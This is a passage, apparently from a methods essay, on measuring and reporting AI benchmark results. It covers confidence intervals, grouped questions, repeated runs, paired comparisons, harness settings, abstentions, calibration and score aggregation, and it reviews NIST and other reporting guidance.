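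Adding questions narrows the interval slowly, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. At the same pass rate, 500 questions give an interval of 3.1 points either way, and it takes about 5,000 to reduce that to 1 point.

Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed, about 71 of 445, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Their review covers only leading conferences, so it leaves out most of what companies publish. They recommend that developers report every benchmark's sample size, show that it is large enough to detect the differences of interest, and give an uncertainty for each main score.

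Their review also casts doubt on the assumption behind the formula. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks chose any of their questions at random, while 27.0% relied at least partly on questions that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A narrow interval around an AIME score wouldn't show how a model handles large numbers.

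### Small benchmarks

The formula uses the observed pass rate in place of the true one, which is risky when there are few questions. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 questions are too few to establish that the true pass rate is 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual interval on simulated benchmarks for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927:

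$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \qquad (z=1.96)$$

For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. They also recommend a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, and it gives almost the same range here. For 85% on HumanEval, the Wilson interval is 78.7% to 89.7%, less than a percentage point from the usual interval at either end. The correction is therefore essential for a test of 20 questions but fairly minor for one of 164. Ignoring connections between the questions can cause a much larger error in a test of any size.

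### Questions that come in groups

MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 grade-school mathematics problems in ten languages each. A model that can't solve a problem in English will probably fail it in French too, so the ten results are partly repeats of each other. If each group has $m$ questions and the results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the score grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

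$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho$$

With Anthropic's models, Miller found a standard error of 1.62 points on MGSM after allowing for groups of related questions, and 0.86 without. The design effect is about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions carry about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored grouping. The prompts in Humanity's First Exam come in families of four, so its standard errors also need to allow for grouping.

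*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows that the ordinary confidence interval can be far too narrow when problems share templates. GSM-Symbolic uses a template to generate many versions of each mathematics problem. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from a small model's results on this benchmark. The standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The ordinary interval stayed the same width, so its coverage of the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

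Miller's remedy estimates the correlation from the benchmark's own results, which works poorly when there are only a few groups. With 10 templates, intervals from a similar method that resamples whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from earlier results on other questions and widened the interval to match, which brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%.

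The correlation is hard to guess without data. It was about 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic templates but only about 0.03 for the 12 code repositories in SWE-bench Verified. Even with a correlation of 0.03, a test of 40 tasks from two repositories gives only as much information as about 26 tasks drawn at random. Qiu could work this out because 129 earlier submissions had published a result for every task.

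### Repeating the run

A model that answers with some randomness adds a further source of error. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2026), in *Beyond the Singular*, describe it with a hierarchical model, meaning one with randomness at two levels. The model being tested has a probability $p_i$ of getting question $i$ right. These probabilities vary between questions, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each of $k$ attempts at the question then succeeds with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. If the score is the average over all $n$ questions and $k$ attempts, its variance is

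$$\text{Var} = \frac{\mu-\mu^2-\sigma^2}{nk} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More attempts reduce the first term, which comes from chance variation in the answers, but not the second, which comes from the choice of questions.

Zhang and colleagues collected 50 answers per question from four open models on four benchmarks. On MuSR, a set of 756 reasoning problems, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.0% with a standard error of 1.00 points. Working backwards through the formula gives a standard error of about 1.65 points for one answer per question, 1.15 for five, and 0.98 for an unlimited number. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the first few repeats.

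The paper also gives the gap between the best and worst single runs, which can be used to check the model's assumptions. For Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K, the formula implies a gap of about 2.3 points across 50 runs, and the actual gap was 2.3. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, it implies about 3 points, but the actual gap was 18.6. Independent random variation on 1,319 questions would almost never produce a gap that large. Something must have affected many answers in the same run, such as a fault in how the answers were extracted, and an interval based on the formula would not account for it.

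Evaluators sometimes try to avoid random variation in scores by setting the temperature, which controls a model's randomness, to zero. Miller advises against this unless zero is the setting of interest, because it can change the score. Suppose a model's chance of being right on true-or-false questions is spread evenly between one third and 1. With sampling, the model will average 67%. At temperature zero, it always gives its likelier answer, which is right on 75% of the questions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% on MuSR when it always chose the most probable next token, about 4 points below its average with sampling.

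Temperature zero doesn't make agents repeatable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two scaffolds. The pass rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and the standard deviation between runs exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Published improvements of 2 or 3 points could easily be noise if they rest on one run each.

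If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the real difference between two agents, each agent needs about $16s^2/\delta^2$ runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. When $s$ is 1.5 points, each agent needs 9 runs for a 2-point gain and 36 for a 1-point gain. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) quotes the same numbers from an analysis of repeated runs on this benchmark. These runs establish only which agent is better on the 500 tasks in the test. Generalizing to other tasks also requires accounting for the choice of questions.

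### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose Model H gets 80% of 1,000 questions right and Model I gets 77%. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, the difference is 3 points, plus or minus 3.6, so Model I could be the better one.

But both models answered the same questions, and a hard question tends to be hard for both. Paired comparison uses this by looking only at the questions on which they differ. If $b$ is the number that only Model H got right and $c$ the number that only Model I got right, the standard error of the difference is

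$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If $b$ is 70 and $c$ is 40, the interval shrinks to about 2 points either way, and Model H is clearly ahead. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives examples where pairing can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison could. Miller calls the gain "free" because it needs no extra questions. But it does need both models' results on every question, which published averages don't provide.

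Developers who claim that two models are equally good need those results even more. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two methods of compressing Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 GSM8K questions. One version scored 74.3% and the other 73.7%, but on average the first alone answered 9.1% of the questions correctly and the second alone 8.5%. An evaluator would need at least 2,730 questions to have a good chance of showing that the two versions are within 2 points of each other, so failing to find a difference on 1,000 isn't evidence that they perform equally.

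Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public records. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

### Does a single number prevent reproduction?

Many single scores can't be reproduced because the evaluator either hasn't published the results for each item or hasn't stated the settings. Rostane argues that collapsing a grader's uncertainty into one score makes comparisons hard to reproduce, but the number of figures in the summary isn't the cause.

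The information an outsider needs depends on which part of the evaluation they want to repeat. Recalculating the average requires only the verdict on each item. Regrading requires the outputs and the grader's settings. Rerunning the model requires the prompts, the exact model version and every setting that affects its answers.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) lists nine settings that an evaluator has to choose, including the prompt template, the maximum answer length, the rule for extracting an answer and whether unusable answers stay in the denominator. One cybersecurity benchmark audited in the paper required models to stop writing at the first new line. Qwen3.6 begins with a passage of reasoning, so it stopped before giving any answers. Its score rose by 85.9 points when that rule was removed, the model had enough room for its reasoning,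 and the reasoning was stripped out before grading.

The grading rule alone can change a score substantially. Singh changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the model's GSM8K score went from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical outputs. An evaluator who had kept those outputs could find the cause in minutes, but nobody could tell from the two scores alone that the model's answers hadn't changed.

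### The same model in three evaluation packages

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) used three popular evaluation packages to run Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. All three packages had the same nominal settings, with 300 questions, no worked examples and no randomness in the answers.

| Package | Score on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | 46.0% |
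| HELM | 61.7% |
| Inspect AI | 67.7% |

With 300 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. That could explain the gap between HELM and Inspect AI, but not the 21.7-point gap between the lowest and highest scores.

The packages measure somewhat different things under the same name. The first compares the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each answer, while Inspect AI shows lettered options and compares the probabilities of the letters. The wording around the questions also differs, and the packages may not have drawn the same 300 questions, so Li and colleagues don't attribute the gap to any one cause. They conclude that to reproduce a score, an outsider needs the package, its version and the code for the task as well as the configuration.

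Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, kept the questions fixed and got an even wider range. Twelve open models answered 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 commonly used configurations. Gemma4-31b's score ranged from 31% to 89%. The biggest influence was whether the evaluator read the answer from the model's text or picked the option with the highest probability. Four of the twelve models came first under at least one configuration, but two of them together won 24 of the 26, so the ranking at the top was steadier than the scores.

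Unstated settings also affect the scores of well-known models. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings but couldn't identify them, since benchmark results often come without the prompt or temperature.

Prompts probably matter less for newer models on simple tests. In Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond as the prompt and temperature changed, a difference that isn't significant on 198 questions. The scaffold matters more for agents. Changing it moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

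A model may also run with different settings from the ones reported. Epoch used OpenRouter to request gpt-oss at three levels of reasoning effort, but one provider, Amazon Bedrock, never received the setting, and the model performed the same there at all three levels. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) raises a similar concern that the software used to run a model can alter its scores, and that researchers don't always name that software.

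### An older example from image generation

Researchers working on image models encountered these problems years earlier with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID runs generated and real images through the neural network Inception-V3 and measures how far apart the two sets of outputs are. A lower distance is better.

Before Inception-V3 can process an image, software has to resize it to 299 by 299 pixels. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) found that the choice of resizing function and image compression changed the result. Many common functions distorted the images, and the review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) reported that inconsistent choices could lead to vastly different scores. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) compared copies of Inception-V3 from different software libraries and found that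 these also gave different results. The paper on resizing came with a standard library, clean-fid, so that researchers could make the same choices.

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, proved that FID computed from a finite number of images is biased, and that the bias differs between models. One model can therefore score better than another just because its bias is smaller, even if both are tested on the same number of images. They proposed estimating what the score would be with infinitely many images.

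Reporting the resizing function and the number of images makes an FID score reproducible but does not remove its bias, so two laboratories can get exactly the same scores and still make a misleading comparison.

### What SpatialBench-UC's files let an outsider check

SpatialBench-UC is a useful test of Rostane's claim because it publishes a summary with several rates and the records behind it. Rostane graded the same 800 images per method twice, before and after tuning the grader's thresholds on human labels. The tuning widened the margin within which two objects count as too close to judge.

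| Method | Pass rate | Grader's coverage | Passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompt only | 14.5% → 11.8% | 28.4% → 23.8% | 22 |
| BoxDiff | 41.1% → 40.4% | 43.4% → 42.5% | 6 |
| GLIGEN | 51.8% → 51.6% | 52.1% → 52.0% | 1 |

GLIGEN's change is 0.1 points before rounding. The boxes it receives usually keep the objects well apart, so a wider margin hardly affects its score. Stable Diffusion 1.5 often puts objects close together.

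The thresholds explain the whole change from 14.5% to 11.8%, because both scores come from the same images. Readers can verify this using the release. Someone who found the two scores in separate papers would probably blame sampling error, since the interval around 14.5% is at least 2.4 points either way.

| What Rostane releases | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Prompts with a hash, a code that changes if any character does | Confirm that they are using the same 200 prompts |
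| Image generation settings, with exact model versions | Generate new images in the same way |
| Grader settings before and after tuning | See which thresholds changed |
| Verdict and confidence for every image, before and after tuning | Recalculate every rate, find the images whose verdicts changed, and compare methods prompt by prompt |
| Human labels for 200 images | Estimate how often the grader errs |
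| Records linking each result to its run and settings | Check which settings produced a table |

The per-image verdicts are the most useful of these. With them, someone who disagrees with Rostane's treatment of undecided images can count those images as failures or leave them out, and can calculate an interval that allows for four images sharing each prompt. The verdicts alone aren't enough to check whether they are right or to repeat the search for the best thresholds, which also requires the images.

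Such records are still uncommon. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None came with per-item outputs for the relevant tasks, and five reported too little for any assessment. Without repeated runs and stored outputs, an outsider can't tell where the noise comes from. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one configuration of LiveMCPBench, a test of how agents use tools, 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent varied between runs, and so did the grader, which writes new marking criteria each time. Grading one stored set of outputs repeatedly would show how much of the spread comes from the grader.

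Per-item results can also expose errors in the answer key. Zhang and colleagues looked for GSM8K questions on which Llama 3.1 70B was nearly always marked wrong but gave fairly consistent answers. They found 18, of which 8 were mislabelled or ambiguous.

Two recent papers aim to make publishing evaluation data routine. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that releasing item-level data should be the default and offers a repository of more than 10.7 million responses. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format that records who ran an evaluation, what settings they used and how they computed the score. The format can also include per-item outputs if they exist.

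The main objection is that published questions can end up in training data, which is a good reason to keep some tests private. An evaluator could still publish a verdict for each numbered question without its text. Outsiders could then recalculate the score and make paired comparisons, although they would have to trust the answer key.

Rostane's claim is therefore right about a common practice but wrong about the cause. Parupudi's headline results are plain accuracies, yet anyone can regenerate them in about ten seconds from the published verdicts. Reproducing a result requires full records, however many rates are reported. Reporting several rates does help with diagnosis. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the fall in coverage alongside the pass rate hints that the grader became more cautious. But someone who had only GLIGEN's three rates and got a pass rate of 45% from their own run couldn't tell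 whether the prompts, images or thresholds differed.

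## Reporting verdicts, abstentions and confidence together

Model A had higher accuracy than Model B, 50% to 46%. A fuller report on the same 100 questions also includes the outcomes other than correct answers, the sampling error, the confidence each model stated, and the answers the grader couldn't judge.

### The full report on Models A and B

Model A got 50 questions right and 50 wrong. Model B got 46 right and 14 wrong, and abstained on 40. If we treat the two sets of results as separate random samples of $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference between two rates is

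$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

The standard error of the difference in accuracy is 7.1 points, so Model A's lead is 4 points, plus or minus 14, and Model B could easily be more accurate. The difference in error rates, 50% against 14%, is 36 points, plus or minus 12, which is far too large to attribute to chance.

A paired comparison is usually more sensitive, but it couldn't establish the accuracy lead either. In the case most favourable to Model A, it got everything right that Model B did, plus four more questions. If two equally good models differed on four questions, one of them would get all four right one time in eight.

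Suppose both models gave a confidence with each answer. Model A stated 90% on all 100 and was right on half, so its calibration error is 0.40. Model B stated 90% on 40 answers, of which 36 were right, and 60% on the other 20, of which 10 were right. Its confidence matched its accuracy on the first group and was 10 points too high on the second, which is a third of its answers, so its calibration error is about 0.03. That gap may be chance, because a perfectly calibrated model that stated 60% on 20 answers would get 10 or fewer right about a quarter of the time.

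Finally, suppose the grader can't decide 8 of Model A's wrong answers and 2 of Model B's right ones. The evaluator doesn't know whether those ten answers are right, so they should report accuracy as a range, between 50% and 58% for Model A and between 44% and 46% for Model B. Dropping the undecided answers would give 54% and 45%, which turns a 4-point lead into a 9-point lead.

The table puts all of this together.

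| Figure | Out of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | All 100 questions | 50 | 44 |
| Failed | All 100 questions | 42 | 14 |
| Undecided by the grader | All 100 questions | 8 | 2 |
| Abstained | All 100 questions | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | All 100 questions | 50–58% | 44–46% |
| Accuracy with sampling error | All 100 questions | 40–67% | 35–56% |
| Error rate | All 100 questions | 42–50% | 14–16% |
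| Error rate with sampling error | All 100 questions | 33–60% | 9–24% |
| Right when it answered | Answers given (100 and 60) | 50–58% | 73–77% |
| Grader's coverage | Answers given (100 and 60) | 92% | 97% |
| Calibration error | Answers given (100 and 60) | 0.32–0.40 | 0.03–0.07 |

In the rows with sampling error, each range extends from the lower Wilson limit for its bottom value to the upper Wilson limit for its top value. The accuracy ranges overlap heavily, but the error-rate ranges do not overlap even after allowing for both kinds of uncertainty. The table's figures depend on the grader's decided verdicts being right, which the evaluator would have to check separately.

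The first four rows are the essential ones. They add up to 100, so readers would notice if one were left out, and they can be used to calculate the bounds on accuracy, the net score or any other score based on counts. A heading should give the date, exact model version, prompt and grader.

The choice of denominator also affects how easy a figure is to game. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), which tests whether evidence supports the claims in AI-written text, divides the number of fully supported claims by the number of all claims that matter, so a system can't raise its score by hiding evidence or giving none. The paper also reports the rate among only the claims whose evidence can be assessed, always next to the share of claims that rate covers. If there are no such claims, it reports the rate as "not estimable" rather than zero. The same entry would be right for a model that never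 answers when reporting its accuracy on answered questions.

Mean confidence can add very little to coverage. Rostane reports pass rate, coverage and mean confidence over all images for each of three image methods. Mean confidence is 0.21, 0.40 and 0.51, and the grader's coverage is 24%, 43% and 52%. The figures are so close because undecided images mostly get a confidence at or near zero. It would be more useful to report how often people agreed with the verdicts at each level of confidence.

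### Who should choose which model

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to a user, an abstention 0, and an error $-L$. Using the true counts, Model A is worth $50-50L$ and Model B is worth $46-14L$. A user of Model B can also ignore the answers with 60% confidence and keep the 40 with 90% confidence, which are worth $36-4L$. A user of Model A can't do this, because its confidence is the same for every answer.

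| Cost of an error, $L$ | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.11 | Model A |
| 0.11 to 1 | Model B, every answer |
| 1 to 9 | Model B, only answers with 90% confidence |
| More than 9 | Neither |

Someone looking for candidate answers to a crossword clue can quickly see which ones fit, so errors do them little harm and they should use Model A. A pharmacist checking doses would want a confident answer from Model B or no answer. The limit of 9 is uncertain, though, because it is based on 4 errors in 40 answers. The true accuracy of those answers could be between 77% and 96%, and at 77% the limit would be only about 3.

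If all ten undecided verdicts went in Model A's favour, it would have 14 more right answers than Model B and 26 more wrong ones, so the first boundary would move from 0.11 to 0.54. A user whose $L$ is 0.3 can't choose between the models until somebody reviews those ten answers.

Abstentions can also be worth more than zero. Suppose a firm sends Model B's 40 unanswered questions to an expert who is always right and charges a fraction $k$ of the value of a right answer for each one. This adds $40(1-k)$ points, which is more than Model A gains from its 4 extra right answers whenever $k$ is below 0.9, even if wrong answers carry no penalty.

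Any single ranking must put one of the two models first, and either order is wrong for some of these users. But if one model gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than another, it is better at every value of $L$. A leaderboard could rank such pairs and show other pairs as trade-offs.

### What each figure adds

None of the main figures can be worked out from the others, so if a report leaves one out, two quite different situations look the same.

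| Left out | Situations that then look the same |
|---|---|
| Abstentions | 50 right and 50 wrong, or 50 right and 50 unanswered |
| Undecided verdicts | 50 clear failures, or 42 failures and 8 answers that may be right |
| Confidence | Model B as described, or Model B stating 90% on all 60 answers |
| Sampling error | A 4-point lead on 100 questions, or on 10,000 |

With 10,000 questions, the margin of error on the accuracy gap would shrink from 14 points to 1.4, and Model A's lead would be too large to attribute to chance. The confidence row matters most to cautious users. If each error loses 5 points, Model B's 40 confident answers score 16 points in total. If Model B stated 90% confidence for every answer, the user would have to accept all 60, losing 24 points, or use none.

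Reporting verdicts, abstentions and confidence together still leaves out how consistent a model is from one run to the next. In NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces AI 800-3, language models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one on word problems about small tables and the other on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered individual table questions more consistently than individual logic questions, but their performance varied more across the table questions than across the logic questions. An evaluator of agents should therefore add a row for repeated runs.

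### Averaging the figures back together

Gilda and Gilda (2026) argue in *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* that averaging the figures in a report makes an evaluation look more trustworthy than its weakest part, a problem they call "trust inflation". In their example, a model scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factuality, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. The mean of 0.79 looks respectable, although the model does badly on factuality.

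The mean hides the weakness, and it can also overstate reliability, depending on what the numbers measure. Averaging repeated measurements of one thing normally makes the result more reliable, unless the measurements share their errors, as three grader models from the same family may do. By the same design-effect formula that applies to grouped questions, three graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to only about 1.15 independent graders, so a report that treats them as three separate confirmations makes the result look more reliable than it is.

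The argument is also strong when an output has to meet every requirement to be usable. Suppose the four scores are the shares of outputs that pass each requirement. Then at most 41% of outputs can pass all four, well below the mean score of 79%. The share could be as low as 16%, and would be about 32% if the requirements were independent. Gilda and Gilda recommend the minimum score as the conservative choice in such cases, but here it is the highest possible share of usable outputs.

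For separate abilities, such as answering in English and in Spanish, Gilda and Gilda accept that the minimum isn't the natural choice. Their evidence on leaderboards mostly concerns separate abilities. They re-ranked 54 models on HELM Lite, a Stanford collection of ten tests, by lowest score instead of mean score, and no model made the top five in both rankings. But the ten scores aren't on comparable scales. The lowest is often the translation test, which uses BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, and good translations usually score far below 1. The ranking by lowest score may largely be a ranking by translation score. On another HELM leaderboard, with 22 models and five tests, four of the top five models stayed in the top five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth to twelfth because it scored only 0.28 on competition mathematics.

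Their main, milder recommendation is that evaluators state which rule they used to combine the scores. This doesn't depend on the minimum being the right rule. They describe a family of rules that sort the scores and weight them by position. Putting all the weight on the lowest score gives the minimum, and equal weights give the mean.

Declaring the rule is good practice, but no rule in this family works for Models A and B. Suppose an evaluator combines accuracy, coverage, and one minus calibration error. From highest to lowest, Model A's scores are 1.00, 0.60 and 0.50, and Model B's are 0.97, 0.60 and 0.46. Model A matches or beats Model B in every position, so Model B can't score higher overall whatever the weights, even though Model B is the better choice for most values of $L$. This happens because coverage gives Model A full credit even for questions it answers wrongly. A useful combined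 score has to start from the value of right and wrong answers to the people who use them.

Gilda and Gilda also want every score to have an expiry date, since static tests can leak into training data within months. A date is easy to add, but their proposed reliability ceilings are harder to defend. They cap evidence from a grader model at 0.70, partly because a 2025 Anthropic study found reasoning models only 25–39% "faithful". That study measured whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers, which has little to do with how accurately they grade. An evaluator who has checked a grader against people should report the error rate they found instead of using the ceiling.

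### A headline score with its parts

A headline score is useful because leaderboards exist to rank models, and a buyer comparing thirty models won't study a table for each. That doesn't justify publishing the score alone. The evaluator can print its components next to it and state what the score assumes about how serious different errors are.

Artificial Analysis does roughly this for AA-Omniscience. It leads with the net score and explains that zero means as many right answers as wrong ones. It then charts accuracy and hallucination rate separately, and labels the results that had a fallback model switched on. The labels matter because, as *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports, Anthropic's Claude Code recorded a switch to the fallback only in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

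For Models A and B, this headline would be 0 to 16 for A and 28 to 32 for B. That order is right for everyone whose $L$ is above 0.54. Anyone with a lower $L$ could work out their own order from the counts. Leaderboards could make this simpler by printing the shares of right, wrong and unanswered questions directly, or by letting readers set the penalty themselves.

A headline score of this kind still leaves out calibration. An evaluator could include calibration by using a proper scoring rule, but only if every model states a confidence, and the result would be harder to explain. For most readers, a net score with a calibration figure beside it is probably the better compromise.

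### Selective reporting, cost and readers' time

Publishing more figures gives developers more to choose from when they write press releases. If a report compares two equally good models on eight independent measures, each developer is almost certain to lead on at least one. Each also has about an 18% chance of a lead that looks statistically significant on at least one measure.

The best protection is to choose the headline figure and the full set of figures to report before anyone sees the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes this kind of preregistration as best practice. The Network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. However, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined public records for 635 benchmarks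 and found no links to preregistrations.

A developer who reports only a single score can still be tempted to choose the benchmark, prompt and number of attempts that give the best result, and readers are less likely to notice than if verdicts, abstentions and confidence were reported together.

Cost is a more serious objection for small evaluators, but some parts of the report cost much more than others. Counting abstentions is nearly free if the grader already labels them. Asking for a confidence makes each answer somewhat more expensive. Human checking costs the most, though little of it may be needed. In the example, ten labels would settle every undecided verdict, which would be enough for the user with an $L$ of 0.3 to choose a model.

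A person can check the decided verdicts by sampling them at random, and the sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the benchmark. If the person checks 100 verdicts and disagrees with none, the rate of disagreement is probably below 3%, whether the grader produced a thousand verdicts or a million. Separating two very close models would take many more labels, and an evaluator who can't collect them should say that the order is uncertain.

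Checking a small sample of results by hand can reveal a serious fault in evaluation software. Gilda and Gilda found that their own software had recorded every failed script as a success because of a mismatch between two of its parts, which their automated tests had missed. If a fifth of the scripts had failed, checking 20 random results by hand would have had a nearly 99% chance of exposing the fault.

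Readers may still ignore the table. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, and all the policy specialists said that people in their field need clear takeaways because they have little time. The researchers' website therefore shows a plain-language summary by default, which might say that nobody documented how a model was prompted, and offers a research view of the same record that lists the missing settings. Interviewees liked this design, but that is weak evidence, because the researchers haven't yet tested whether the summaries lead to better decisions.

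A summary for Models A and B could be "Model B leaves 40 of 100 questions unanswered but makes about a third as many errors as Model A. The test is too small to show which model is more accurate." Someone who reads only this summary learns more than they would from the two accuracy scores.

### What official guidance asks for

Voluntary official guidance now supports much of this. NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, its practices for automated benchmark evaluations, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff, but the agency also wanted comments from procurement specialists and others who use evaluation reports.

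The results section of the NIST AI 800-2 draft covers statistical uncertainty, sharing data and qualifying claims, and suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that the section doesn't cover asking a model for its confidence. The comment comes from the group behind the twelve reliability metrics for agents. They ask NIST to add confidence, repeated runs and worst-case outcomes, and to warn evaluators that grading errors can distort calibration more than accuracy.

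AI 800-3, published the following month, asks evaluators to state whether they mean accuracy on the fixed set of test questions or on the wider population of similar questions. The intervals for Models A and B describe accuracy on the wider population. If a buyer cared only about those exact 100 questions, the uncertainty would come only from variation between runs, not from the choice of questions. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the wider population.

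A third NIST document, the August 2026 draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. This fits the result for Models A and B, where the best choice depends on a cost that only the user knows.

The International Network's July 2026 document is the most explicit about single scores. It calls summary statistics such as mean accuracy "insufficient on their own" and tells evaluators to keep full logs of both the tested model and the grader. Evaluators should also report results with standard errors or intervals and check automatic graders against human judgments on a representative sample. The metric should match the purpose. For example, a hiring tool might need to avoid missing strong candidates or to filter out weak ones.

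The International Network doesn't ask evaluators to report a separate abstention rate or the tested model's confidence. It treats refusals mainly as something to look for when debugging a test. An evaluator could therefore follow its guidance and still publish a score that counts "I don't know" as an error.

### What evaluators publish

Most public results fall short of even the existing guidance. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and grouped them by model, benchmark and metric. In 96.5% of the groups, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, usually the temperature or the maximum answer length. Some of these settings may exist in papers that the collection missed. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Of the 181 groups with scores from different organisations, just over half had scores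 that differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

Shared formats make fuller reporting easier without requiring it. *Every Eval Ever* has fields for standard errors and confidence intervals, and by May 2026 its database held more than 200,000 results. But it accepts partial records, because a stricter standard would exclude most existing results. It also keeps conflicting scores, such as LLaMA 65B's 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, which came from different evaluation software.

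Among developers' reports, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 comes fairly close to full reporting on factual questions. According to its summary, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the error bars. A reader who saw only the accuracy would see an improvement. The card has no section on calibration, so it doesn't show whether users can tell the extra correct answers from the extra incorrect ones.

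Other evaluations leave out different parts. AA-Omniscience reports verdicts and abstentions but no confidence. The leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam reports accuracy and calibration error but no abstention rate. SpatialBench-UC reports its grader's undecided verdicts and gives each verdict a confidence score, but doesn't present that score as a calibrated probability. Each part of the report on Models A and B is already in use, but none of these evaluations includes all of them.
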